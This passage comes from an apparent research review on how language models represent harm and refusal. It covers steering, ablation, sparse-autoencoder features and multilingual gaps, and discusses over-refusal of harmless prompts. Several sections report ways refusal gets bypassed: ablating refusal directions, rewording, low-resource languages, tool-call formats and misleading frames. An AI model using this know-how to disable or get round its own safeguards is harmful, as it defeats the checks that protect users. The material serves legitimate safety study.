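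The researchers started with the ten features at each layer whose directions were closest to the refusal direction. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to "I", the word with which these models usually begin a refusal, by combining a gradient with the change in the feature's activity when they removed the refusal direction. They repeated this for seven categories of harm in CatQA and kept the 20 most important features for each. They classified the features that appeared on all seven lists (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) as refusal features, and the rest as harm features, which apply to some categories but not all.

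To test whether harm features drive refusal features, Yeo and colleagues multiplied the activity of the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features on the closing template tokens. The suppression rate is the share of the refusal features' activity that disappears:

$$\text{suppression} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

If the activity falls from 10 to 5.2, for example, the rate is 0.48. The control was a random set with a hundred times as many features.

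| Model | Features changed | Suppression of refusal features | Fall in the probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm features | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random features | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm features | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random features | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The harm features clearly influence the refusal features, but the influence may be weaker in ordinary use than in these measurements. An autoencoder feature is normally either inactive or positive, and multiplying an active one by −3 makes it negative, which no prompt would do. Setting the harm features to zero would show more directly how much refusal normally depends on them.

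The labels for the two groups are also less certain than the numerical results. A feature that represents harm in general should appear on all seven lists, so Yeo and colleagues would count it as a refusal feature. Their published examples suggest that this happened. One of Llama's refusal features is described as "themes related to violence and the consequences of conflict", while others concern caution, restriction and approval. The experiment may therefore show that features for particular kinds of harm activate a mixture of general harm features and refusal features. This would fit Park and colleagues' finding that signals for particular categories feed into a shared harm signal in later layers.

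The refusal features were most active on the closing template tokens, which agrees with the grouping that Zhao and colleagues found at the decision position. Yeo and colleagues also removed those tokens, and refusals dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to the unfamiliar format, not necessarily to missing refusal features, which supports the doubt raised earlier about that experiment.

The harm features and refusal features can also change by different amounts. Yeo and colleagues compared harmful requests that the models refused with versions reworded to look harmless, which the models answered. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% less active on the reworded versions, but the harm features were only 10% less active. In Gemma, the drops were 73% and 49%, so in that model the rewording also hid much of the harm.

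### From detection to refusal in Sarvam-30B

Gemma and Llama usually begin a refusal with the first word of the reply. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so the harm it perceives in the prompt has to influence a verdict that comes much later. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan study this process in Sarvam-30B, Sarvam AI's reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, and in 18 of its 19 layers the feed-forward step includes 128 small networks, called experts. Each token passes through six of these and through one additional expert that all tokens share.

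The researchers used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a closely matched harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They computed a harm direction for each language from these prompts. At layer 11, the directions were very similar across languages. Those for the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English one. Layer 11 is one of the middle layers, where a probe has the most trouble telling which language the prompt is in.

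This could mean that the model has a concept of harm that doesn't depend on language, or that it converts everything to English first. When it replies in an Indian language, 90% to 95% of the characters in its reasoning are still plain Latin characters, and by layer 9 the logit lens gives English words such as "harmful" and "unfortunately". The cosines may also be somewhat inflated because every language uses translations of the same 100 pairs, so any other difference within a pair would also be shared across languages.

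Kompella and Mahajan then compared activations from refused and answered requests at the point where the model outputs its verdict. The difference between them had a length of 2.2 at layer 4, 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer. It was almost perpendicular to the harm direction, though researchers disagree about what such angles mean. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in its middle layers and produces the refusal in its late ones. Some of the increase in length may be unrelated to refusal, because activations generally get longer from layer to layer. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) correct for this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* by dividing by the average activation length at each layer.

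If the late layers simply read off the harm signal, a stronger signal in the middle should make a refusing word more likely at the output. The researchers added the harm direction once, at layer 10, and used the logit lens to follow the probability of such a word through the later layers:

| Layer | Change in log-probability | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.70 | 5.5 |
| 12 | +1.62 | 5.1 |
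| 14 | +0.62 | 1.9 |
| 18 (output) | −1.31 | 0.27 |

The paper describes the effect as fading within about two layers. In its figures, nearly all of the effect remains at layer 12, about a third at layer 14, and none at the output. Adding the direction at several layers at once didn't change this.

But even without steering, the refusing word's log-probability at that position was about −38 at the output, which is far below one in a trillion. The model may have been about to write something else, such as the start of its reasoning. The failure of a single injection is therefore weaker evidence about how refusal works than it would be in a model that normally refuses with its first word.

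Adding the same direction at layer 10 for every generated token worked much better. It made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had answered (95% interval 50% to 78%) and 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. In a separate comparison of layers, the harm direction restored between 80% and 93% of refusals when added at layer 5, 8 or 10, but only 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. It evidently has to be added before roughly layer 12 to have its full effect. The refusal direction, taken from the verdict position, didn't reliably cause refusals.

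Kompella and Mahajan infer that the model builds a refusal over the course of its reply rather than in a single pass. This could happen if steering makes the model write in its reasoning that a request is dangerous, and that text then leads it to refuse. A researcher could test this by giving the steered reasoning to an unsteered model. However, repeated steering is a much larger intervention than a single injection, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of generating text. Their conclusion also probably doesn't apply to all models, because Lee, Breck and Arditi got refusals from Gemma by adding features to the prompt alone.

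### A writer and an opposer

To find which components produce the refusal, Kompella and Mahajan multiplied each component's activation by the gradient of the refusing word's score. The product estimates how much the component contributes to that score. Nearly the whole effect came from the last layer, where the experts contributed +9.5 and the attention step −8.9. The researchers call the experts a writer and the attention step an opposer. They tested both by changing the strength of each, and measured the damage to the model by its perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

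| Change in the last layer | Harmful requests newly refused | Perplexity compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output halved | 54% | 1.09 times |
| Attention output cut to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 times |
| Expert output doubled | 50% | 2.16 times |
| Shared expert's output tripled | 0% | 23.7 times |
| A few attention heads edited or removed | 0% to 3% | 0.94 to 1.01 times |

Halving the attention output restored more than half of the refusals with few side effects, and the model refused only one of 35 harmless requests. Strengthening the writer damaged the model. The 50% in the table comes from only six cases, and those outputs were garbled rather than clear refusals.

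Opposing refusal may not be the attention step's normal function. The researchers weakened the entire step, which does many other things, and editing the heads that seemed most responsible had no effect. However, some other models also have late components that push against refusal. Nguyen and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to refuse in three different ways, and the same attention head at layer 30 worked against refusal each time. Cheng and colleagues' Gemma head with a strongly negative score is another example.

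Kompella and Mahajan repeated the component analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, and again found a late writer and an opposer of equal estimated strength. Strengthening the writer raised refusals by at most 24 percentage points before the text became incoherent. This version of Qwen doesn't write out reasoning, so the claims that refusal builds up during generation rest on Sarvam-30B alone. Another weakness is that a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged which replies were refusals. It agreed with a search for stock phrases in 38 of 39 cases, but Kompella and Mahajan report no large check by people.

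### Why the same request gets different answers in different languages

Models often answer a harmful request in one language that they refuse in another. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B complied with 7% of the harmful requests in English and 28% in the Indian languages. Sarvam-30B's harm directions are very similar across languages, so Kompella and Mahajan argue that this gap arises in the later layers and isn't a failure to detect harm.

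They propose that each language may use different experts in later layers to turn harm into a refusal, so training on English refusals might leave the other languages' routes weak. For each language, they listed the ten experts at each layer whose use correlated most strongly with harm. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two at layer 18, which is no more than expected by chance. They didn't swap or block experts to test the proposed mechanism.

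In Sarvam-30B, harmful and harmless requests are also further apart in English than in the Indian languages, even though the difference points in nearly the same direction. The English harm direction has a length of 37.4 before scaling, compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages. Cosines compare only direction, so they don't measure this difference in detection.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* shows a similar pattern in 23 languages, with Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that are common on the web, such as English and Japanese, but 43.9% of those in rare languages, such as Swahili and Khmer. A harm direction taken from the common languages also separated harmful from harmless requests well in most of the other languages. But harmful requests in the rare languages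 scored lower along that direction, and the researchers had to add more of it to get the most refusals.

A model can detect harm and still fail to refuse. Suppose a model refuses when its harm reading exceeds 10, and harmless requests average 3 in every language. If harmful requests average 14 in English and 9 in Swahili, an observer can tell harmful from harmless in both languages, but the model will usually refuse only in English. The Swahili signal is present but usually too weak to trigger a refusal. In the study, moving a classifier's cut-off using one or two labelled examples per class in the new language often improved it, which supports this explanation. But a weak signal can't explain every failure, because some requests still weren't refused after the researchers added the direction.

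Other researchers see more serious failures to detect harm. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* describes earlier work that blamed poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. In its own tests, a refusal direction transferred better from some languages than others, depending on how well safety training had worked in the source language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that the shared direction fails in four African languages when prompts express harm in local terms, and criticises earlier work for relying on literal translations. The Sarvam-30B prompts are also translations, so the high cosine similarities may not extend to harm that people would describe differently in Tamil than in English.

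### What post-training adds to a base model

Earlier sections showed that base models can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, could teach the model to act on that information, or it could build a new representation to do so. OLMo 3 is useful for studying which of these happens because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases copies of the model from many points in its training.

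Reblitz-Richardson measured a "moral subspace" at 25 stages of OLMo 3 7B's training. The subspace is spanned by three difference-of-means directions, each computed from a different dataset of moral and neutral texts, including fables and everyday statements. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, the subspace already had a cosine of 0.869 with its final form. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example replies, rotated it by about 40 degrees (a cosine of 0.757), and later training barely moved it.

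Refusal changed much more. Reblitz-Richardson took the difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the decision position of the base model and compared it with the chat model's refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.155, about twice the chance level from the matched control. It hardly changed over the last stage of pretraining, so the base model wasn't gradually developing the chat model's refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training builds the refusal mechanism almost from scratch.

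The study contrasts this 0.155 with a cosine of 0.999 for the moral subspace, which makes the difference look larger than it is. The 0.999 compares the end of pretraining with the fully pretrained model, so it was bound to be high. The fairer comparison is across post-training, where the cosine is 0.757 for the moral subspace and 0.155 for the refusal direction. The choice of token position also matters, because the moral directions come from the words of a text, while the refusal direction comes from a template token that a base model has presumably seen little of. A comparison at the last instruction token would show how much of the low refusal cosine is due to this choice.

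This can be true even though Arditi and colleagues found that the refusal direction was already present in base models, because a direction may separate two groups of prompts while accounting for little of the difference between them. Suppose the averages of the two groups are 10 units apart in the base model. They are then 1.55 units apart along a direction that has a cosine of 0.155 with that difference, which is plenty to separate the groups if the activations within each group vary by only 0.3 along it.

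Other comparisons of base and chat models also show that post-training changes refusal a great deal. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the refusal direction differs between the two and transfers poorly from base to chat models, whereas the truthfulness direction stays very similar.

The result also depends on the training method. Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models to refuse, using example replies, example replies with written reasoning about safety, or preferences between better and worse replies. Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the resulting directions also differed from one another. Training with written reasoning gave the most distinctive direction in all three models. The preference method used partly different prompts, so the clearest comparison is between training on replies with and without reasoning.

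### Which moral knowledge refusal uses

A model that can judge right and wrong might refuse a request because it has judged the request to be wrong, or because of a narrower signal for harm. Reblitz-Richardson tested these two explanations in OLMo 3 with matched pairs of requests, like the earlier pair about embezzlement. The test used interchange patching, which runs the model on one request and inserts activations from the other. It measured how far this moved the activations at the decision position along the refusal direction and along a direction for moral judgement, which separates approval from disapproval.

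Reblitz-Richardson restricted the inserted activations to part of the moral subspace to measure how much of the full effect depends on that part. The table gives the share that remained as the subspace was widened from one direction to sixteen.

| Moral directions included | Effect on refusal | Effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

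Adding more moral directions kept increasing the share of the effect on judgement that was reproduced, but the share for refusal levelled off at about a quarter. The harm direction alone reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal. This suggests that OLMo 3 refuses because of perceived harm and makes little use of the rest of its moral knowledge. About three-quarters of the effect on refusal comes from outside the moral subspace, and the study doesn't fully identify its source.

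The evidence for the contrast is moderate. With 42 pairs, the 95% interval for a related measure of the gap between refusal and judgement includes zero, running from −0.07 to 0.39. The experiment also measured projections rather than replies. In a separate test of harmful intent, OLMo 3 refused only about 17% of the most serious requests, so it may be a poor guide to how models that refuse more often work.

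In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, which refused nine of ten such requests, the moral subspace reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while harm alone reproduced 0.59. Llama therefore seems to use much more of its moral knowledge when it refuses. The result for Qwen 2.5 7B fell between the two and was inconclusive with 19 pairs.

If refusal and moral judgement share more mechanisms in Llama than in OLMo 3, removing refusal should damage Llama's judgement more. Ablating the refusal direction lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while random ablations had almost no effect. In OLMo 3, ablating the refusal direction lowered accuracy from 75% to 73%. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives an example of damaged judgement in Qwen 2.5 14B. After aggressive pruning of the weights behind refusal,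 the model sometimes explained that a request was harmful because of its spelling mistakes or unclear wording. These are selected examples, and heavy pruning can impair a model in many ways, so they don't show that refusal and the understanding of harm normally depend on the same weights.

GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it replies. Its refusal direction is closely aligned with its representation of harm, but Reblitz-Richardson didn't run an interchange test to check whether perceived harm causes its refusals. He instead wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it. When this text argued that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all seven requests tested. When it argued that a harmful request was harmless, the model answered six of ten, and five of ten in a repeat. The samples are small, but the harm this model perceives in the prompt doesn't fully determine its reply, because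 the reasoning that follows can still change it.

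## Whether harm and refusal are one direction or two

A model that detects harm and then refuses might represent harmfulness and refusal along one direction or two. Several studies have measured the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions, and their results conflict. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2, which is an angle of about 84 degrees. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer of Sarvam-30B. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found the two directions much more closely aligned. In eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the cosines were between 76% and 97% of the highest value their data would allow.

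### Directions from different positions

The studies took their directions from different places in the text:

| Study | Harm direction | Refusal direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Llama 2 | Harmful minus harmless, at the last instruction token | Refused minus answered, at the decision position | About 0.1 |
| *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Sarvam-30B | Harmful minus harmless, in the prompt | Refused minus answered, where the model gives its verdict | At most 0.10 |
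| Rodríguez and colleagues, eight models | Harmful minus harmless, at the decision position | Refused minus answered among harmful requests, at the decision position | 0.76 to 0.97 of the ceiling |

The first two studies took the harm and refusal directions from different token positions, while Rodríguez and colleagues took both from the decision position. This is probably the main reason for the disagreement.

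Zhao and colleagues built both the harmful and the refused averages mainly from AdvBench and JailbreakBench requests that the model refused. Each of their directions therefore contains both the harm part $a$ and the refusal part $b$ defined in the opening section. The low cosine shows that the difference between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones changes a lot over the template tokens. Refusal may have replaced harm as the main part of that difference by the decision position, as the researchers argue, or the model may have encoded the same information in a new direction.

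The same property can have very different directions even at one position. Rodríguez and colleagues gave models each request in two forms, a conversational form that asked for an answer in prose and a tool form that asked the model to call a software tool, such as a function that sends email. They then computed a harm direction for each form. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions had a cosine of 0.22, although estimates from separate halves of the data for a single form had a cosine of 0.99. Each direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in the other form, with an AUC of 0.81 for the conversational direction on tool requests and 0.92 for the tool direction on conversational requests.

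Two directions that both track harm can have a cosine of 0.22. A cosine of 0.1 between directions measured at two different positions is therefore weak evidence for two concepts. It is weaker still in Sarvam-30B, where a whole passage of reasoning can come between the positions. A useful control would be to compute the harm direction, or the direction for an unrelated property such as the prompt's language, at both positions. This would show how much a direction changes with position alone.

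It also isn't obvious how low a cosine of 0.1 is. Zhao and colleagues judge it against the cosines between individual prompts and the refusal direction, but those compare an activation with a direction, not two directions. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. By that standard, 0.1 is a small but real overlap. But activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others, so chance overlaps may be larger than this.

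In Sarvam-30B, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions at layer 11 ranged from 0.04 for English to 0.15 for Tamil. Harm was still related to whether the model refused, since refused and answered replies differed along the harm direction by up to 0.95 standard deviations, at layer 9. The refusal direction from the verdict position didn't reliably cause refusals, so its angle to the harm direction may be weak evidence about the signal that controls refusal.

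Rodríguez and colleagues divide their cosines by a ceiling because sampling noise makes two estimates of the same direction differ. One can estimate the ceiling by computing a direction twice, from separate halves of the data, and taking the cosine between the results. If that cosine is 0.9 and the cosine between harm and refusal is 0.72, the corrected value is 0.72/0.9 = 0.8. The other two studies give uncorrected cosines, but this can't explain the disagreement, because raising 0.1 to 0.8 would require a ceiling of 0.125, which would mean the directions were almost entirely noise.

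### Two features that look like one

Taking both directions from the same position removes one problem and leaves the confound between harm and refusal. Suppose that harm and refusal are perpendicular features of equal strength, with harm along (1, 0) and refusal along (0, 1). The model refuses 96% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones. The harmful prompts then average (1, 0.96) and the harmless ones (0, 0.02), so the difference of means is

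$$(1,\ 0.96) - (0,\ 0.02) = (1,\ 0.94)$$

This vector has a length of 1.37, so its cosine is 1/1.37 = 0.73 with the harm axis and 0.94/1.37 = 0.68 with the refusal axis. Even if a researcher calls it the harm direction, it is almost as closely aligned with the refusal axis as with the harm axis.

The problem gets worse if the refusal direction comes from the same prompts. Suppose the model refuses 96 of 100 harmful prompts and 2 of 100 harmless ones. Harmful prompts then make up 98% of the refused group and 4% of the answered group, so the difference between refused and answered prompts is (0.94, 1). Its cosine with the harm direction, (1, 0.94), is 0.998, so two perpendicular features have produced nearly identical directions.

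Rodríguez and colleagues avoided part of this by computing the refusal direction from harmful requests only. If those requests were all equally harmful, harm would cancel out and the direction would be (0, 1). But models tend to refuse the worse requests, and in their study refusal became more likely as the harm reading rose. The refused harmful requests may therefore be more harmful than the answered ones. The table shows how this extra harm affects the cosine, with the extra harm given as a fraction of the gap between harmful and harmless requests.

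| Extra harm in the refused requests | Refusal direction | Cosine with (1, 0.94) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0.68 |
| 0.11 | (0.11, 1) | 0.76 |
| 0.30 | (0.30, 1) | 0.87 |
| 0.64 | (0.64, 1) | 0.97 |

Perpendicular features could thus produce the whole reported range of cosines. The upper end requires a large difference in harm between the refused and answered requests, though, and the example assumes that the model refuses nearly everything harmful. In conversation, six of the eight models refused so consistently that the researchers couldn't estimate a refusal direction there. When the models could call tools and were told to do so, they refused between 10% and 79% of harmful requests. If the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests differ by 50 points instead of 94, the harm direction becomes (1, 0.5), and a cosine of 0.76 already requires a difference in harm of 0.42 between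 refused and answered requests. Mixing could therefore explain the high cosines, but it wouldn't always produce them.

Rodríguez and colleagues use the harm direction as a stand-in for refusal and call the match approximate. The match is weakest in Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.76 and 0.78 of the ceiling. When they plotted every request by its harm and refusal readings, the points fell close to a straight line for most models. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the tool requests levelled off while the conversational ones kept rising. A single direction wouldn't produce this bend, so the plot is some evidence for a second dimension even at the decision position. They consider their result consistent with the separation that Zhao and colleagues found.

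### One feature that looks like two

A natural way to separate refusal from harm is to use harmless prompts that the model refuses. But these prompts usually contain alarming words, which add another feature to the comparison. Suppose harm and refusal are one feature, on the first axis, and alarming words are another, on the second. The harmful and harmless prompts contain the same kinds of words, so their difference is (1, 0). The refused harmless prompts activate the shared feature half as strongly as the harmful ones, which is enough for a refusal, and they contain many alarming words. They differ from ordinary answered prompts by (0.5, 1).

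In this example, refusal and harm are the same feature, but the cosine between (1, 0) and (0.5, 1) is 0.45, so a researcher might conclude that they are largely separate. Comparing the over-refused prompts with answered prompts that contain similar words would cancel the second axis, leaving a difference of (0.5, 0), whose cosine with (1, 0) is 1. Kwon retracted an earlier reading of refusal as a "separate feature" when testing claims against controls.

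The same difficulty affects the most detailed comparison of the two kinds of refusal. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B five kinds of task, including translation and sentiment analysis. Some of the text to be processed was alarming. For example, one prompt asked for the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" They counted a refusal of such a task as over-refusal, because labelling a sentence as negative harms nobody. To compute a direction for each kind of refusal, they took the average for refused harmful prompts and the average for over-refused prompts, and subtracted the average for answered harmless prompts from both.

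At layer 17, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41. When the researchers extended the study to twelve tasks and 3,725 prompts, the similarity was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The evidence for two separate directions is therefore much weaker outside the original experiment.

These values fit several explanations. If harm and refusal are perpendicular features of equal strength, the harmful-refusal direction is (1, 1) and the over-refusal direction is (0, 1), which gives a cosine of 0.71, close to Llama's 0.67. A single feature combined with alarming words could give the same value. Gemma's 0.90 could mean that the model represents the over-refused tasks as harmful, or that refusal contributes much more than harm to both directions.

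Subtracting the same baseline also affects the cosine. If the three averages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions, which both start at the baseline, meet at 60 degrees. Their cosine is then 0.5 even though the refused groups have nothing special in common. Against this benchmark, 0.41 shows no particular similarity and 0.90 shows a lot. The benchmark depends on how far apart the groups are, but zero is clearly the wrong one. Using a separate set of answered prompts for each direction would remove the part of this effect that comes from sampling noise.

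Maskey and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of refusal depend on the same direction. Their comparison used the harmful-refusal direction and an earlier method of their own that steers differently for each task:

| Intervention | Over-refusal rate | Harmful-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 65% |
| Ablate the harmful-refusal direction | 25% | 20% |
| Steer separately for each task | 0% | 30% |

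Ablating a single global direction removed more than half of the refusals of harmful requests and more than half of the over-refusals (refusals of harmless requests), which is hard to explain if the two are unrelated. The task-specific method eliminated over-refusal, so the global direction doesn't capture everything that causes it. But the task-specific method also removed more than half of the harmful-request refusals, so neither method cleanly isolates over-refusal.

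Maskey and colleagues argue that over-refusal takes a different direction in each task, whereas harmful refusal has a common one. In Llama, the best single direction captured 79.7% of the set of harmful-refusal directions and 46.9% of the set of over-refusal directions. In Qwen 2.5 7B the figures were 78.9% and 74.6%, and in Gemma 73.5% and 67.3%. Most tasks in the larger Llama dataset produced fewer than 20 over-refusals, and averages from so few examples are noisy, which would also make the directions look more varied. The researchers regard the claim about over-refusal as established only for Llama.

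### More than one way to refuse

Asking whether harm and refusal are one direction or two assumes that refusal has a single direction, as Arditi and colleagues proposed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested that assumption in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat, using eleven sets of prompts that a model should decline or tends to decline. Six sets concern safety or content policy: two general safety sets, hate speech, help with crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Two involve things the model can't do, such as handling an unsupported kind of input or having human experiences. Another two contain requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last contains harmless questions that sound dangerous.

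For each set, the researchers subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for refused ones, measured near the decision position. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to perpendicular. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for missing capabilities and unclear requests. Ten of the eleven directions used the same pool of harmless prompts, so the triangle benchmark applies here too. Even unrelated groups of prompts would typically give a cosine of about 0.5. The clusters are more informative, because a shared baseline wouldn't by itself make the safety directions more similar to each other than to the rest.

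The directions had similar effects when used for steering. The researchers chose 100 prompts that called for a refusal and 100 harmless ones, so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. In Gemma, adding any of the eleven directions raised refusals to 92–100% in the first group and 93–100% in the second. At that strength the model refuses nearly everything, so the directions could hardly have different effects. At weaker settings, the researchers report much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, although directions from the second cluster took effect a little more gradually.

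The other models had exceptions. Qwen's direction for incomplete requests left the two rates at 50% and 47%, almost where they had started. With the corresponding direction in Llama, the rates reached only 65% and 70%. The directions also changed how the models refused. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the one for human experiences made the model stress that it isn't human. Directions from safety prompts produced warnings about harm or illegality.

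Ablation suggests that refusal has several components. The table gives the share of refused prompts that the model stopped refusing after the researchers removed a direction.

| Direction removed | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one set of prompts (lowest to highest of eleven) | 0% to 14.1% | 14.1% to 39.1% | 0.9% to 73.5% |
| From a mixture of all eleven sets | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

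Adding one component can be enough to make a model refuse, but removing one may leave others that can still cause refusal. A direction derived from mixed prompts would contain part of each component, or more of what they share, so removing it should have a broader effect. The paper's claim that ablating the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse needs checking, because it is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% that this direction achieved in Gemma, unless the pool used for the table contains mostly other kinds of refusal.

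The researchers use sparse autoencoder features to explain the shared effect of steering. Directions for different kinds of refusal activate a small core of shared features, plus others specific to one kind. Steering with ten of the highest-ranked features made Gemma and Llama refuse more often, while random features had much weaker effects. A language model that helped label the core features linked some of them to harm when they appeared on safety prompts, and to missing capabilities when they appeared on requests beyond a model's abilities. This could mean that the core represents something like "do not comply", whatever the reason. The researchers measured the features just before the reply, and note that measuring at earlier positions would help separate features driven by the request from those driven by the coming response.

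According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that several independent directions can mediate refusal and that these form "concept cones". A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basis directions in which no weight is negative. For example, the cone between (1, 0) and (0, 1) includes (1, 1) and (3, 1) but not (1, −1). If every direction in that cone can produce refusals, the cosine between two working refusal directions could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A harm direction could then be nearly perpendicular to one refusal direction and close to another in the same model.

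### Contrasts that could settle it

The most informative measurement would use all four combinations of harm and refusal at the same token position. Let $\mu_{HR}$ and $\mu_{HA}$ be the average activations for harmful requests that the model refuses and answers, and $\mu_{BR}$ and $\mu_{BA}$ the same for benign requests. Then

$$\hat a = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{HR} - \mu_{BR}) + (\mu_{HA} - \mu_{BA})\right]$$

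$$\hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{HR} - \mu_{HA}) + (\mu_{BR} - \mu_{BA})\right]$$

Each difference in $\hat a$ compares requests with the same outcome, so refusal cancels. Each difference in $\hat b$ compares requests of the same kind, so harm cancels if the refused and answered requests are equally severe. All four averages appear in both formulas, two with the same sign in each and two with opposite signs. If the averages are equally noisy, the shared prompts therefore don't systematically raise or lower the cosine, as a common baseline would.

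Alarming words can still skew the comparison if they are more common in the refused benign requests than in the answered ones. A better way to obtain harmless refusals would be to forbid an innocent topic. One system prompt could tell the model to decline all requests for recipes, and another could tell it to decline all requests for poems. The model would refuse a request for a cake recipe under the first prompt and answer the same request under the second, so neither harm nor the wording of the request would differ. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* already includes refusals of harmless requests that are incomplete or unsupported, but those requests differ from ordinary ones in other ways.

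Harmful requests that the model answers are harder to find. The tool experiments by Rodríguez and colleagues supply many, because Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of harmful requests in conversation but only 10% when told to call tools. Comparing the two forms would mix the effect of refusal with the effect of the format. Researchers could measure the effect of the format on harmless requests that the model answers in both forms, and subtract it.

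Computing $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ at both the last instruction token and the decision position would show how much of the angle between them comes from position. If the harm directions at the two positions are more similar to each other than either is to the refusal direction at its own position, the model probably represents harm and refusal separately. If the harm and refusal directions are similar at the same position but each changes greatly between positions, the low cosines in Llama 2 and Sarvam-30B mostly reflect where the researchers measured.

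According to Zhao and colleagues, Siu and colleagues held refusal constant by comparing refused harmful prompts with refused harmless ones at the end of the template, and found that the resulting direction may not cause refusals effectively. A weak effect is what we should expect whether harm and refusal are one feature or two. If they are one, the two groups of prompts should look nearly the same to the model, and the difference between them should be mostly noise. If they are two, the difference should contain harm, but adding it so late may leave the model too little computation to turn it into a refusal.

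Interventions provide better evidence than the angle between the directions. In the fairer version of the reply inversion task, with both directions added at the same tokens, only the harmfulness direction changed the model's answers much. If they were the same direction, adding either one at the same strength would have the same effect. Repeating the task with $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ from the decision position, after removing each one's overlap with the other, would test whether the model still represents harmfulness separately from refusal when it begins to reply.

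## When perceived harm and refusal come apart

A model may refuse less often because it perceives less harm, or because it has to perceive more harm before it refuses. To tell these explanations apart, it helps to treat refusal as a function of the harm reading, with a refusal threshold that depends on the setting. The setting could be the language of the request, the tools the model can use or the role it plays. A logistic curve is a convenient way to write this:

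$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - \tau_s)/w_s}}$$

Here $r$ is the harm reading, $\tau_s$ is the refusal threshold in setting $s$, and $w_s$ controls how gradually refusal rises around the threshold. A small $w_s$ gives a sharp switch from answering to refusing, and a large one gives a nearly flat curve.

If a request has a reading of 6, the threshold is 4 and $w_s$ is 1, the model refuses 88% of the time. The refusal rate drops to 27% if the reading falls to 3, or if the reading stays at 6 but the threshold rises to 7. The replies look the same in both cases, but a detector that reads harm from the activations could still catch the request at a reading of 6, and would probably miss it at 3.

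### Harm as a trigger

Mann, Caspary and colleagues, in *Refusal Is More Than A Single Direction*, an undated manuscript, propose that harm triggers refusal once it exceeds a threshold. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 4B. They placed harmful and harmless requests inside the same misleading frames, which are designed to get past refusals, so the model answered a good share of the harmful ones. They then computed a harmfulness direction with Fisher's linear discriminant:

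$$\psi \propto S_w^{-1}\,(\mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}})$$

The matrix $S_w$ measures how much activations vary within each group. If the group means differ by 2 in two coordinates, but the first has a within-group variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, their weights are 0.5 and 2. The method gives more weight to coordinates that vary less within each group, whereas the difference of means would weight these two equally.

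Readings along $\psi$ were lowest for harmless requests, intermediate for harmful requests that the model answered, and highest for harmful requests that it refused. A refusal threshold would produce this ordering. However, the harmful average includes refused requests, so $\psi$ probably contains some of the refusal signal too, and that alone would raise the readings of refused requests.

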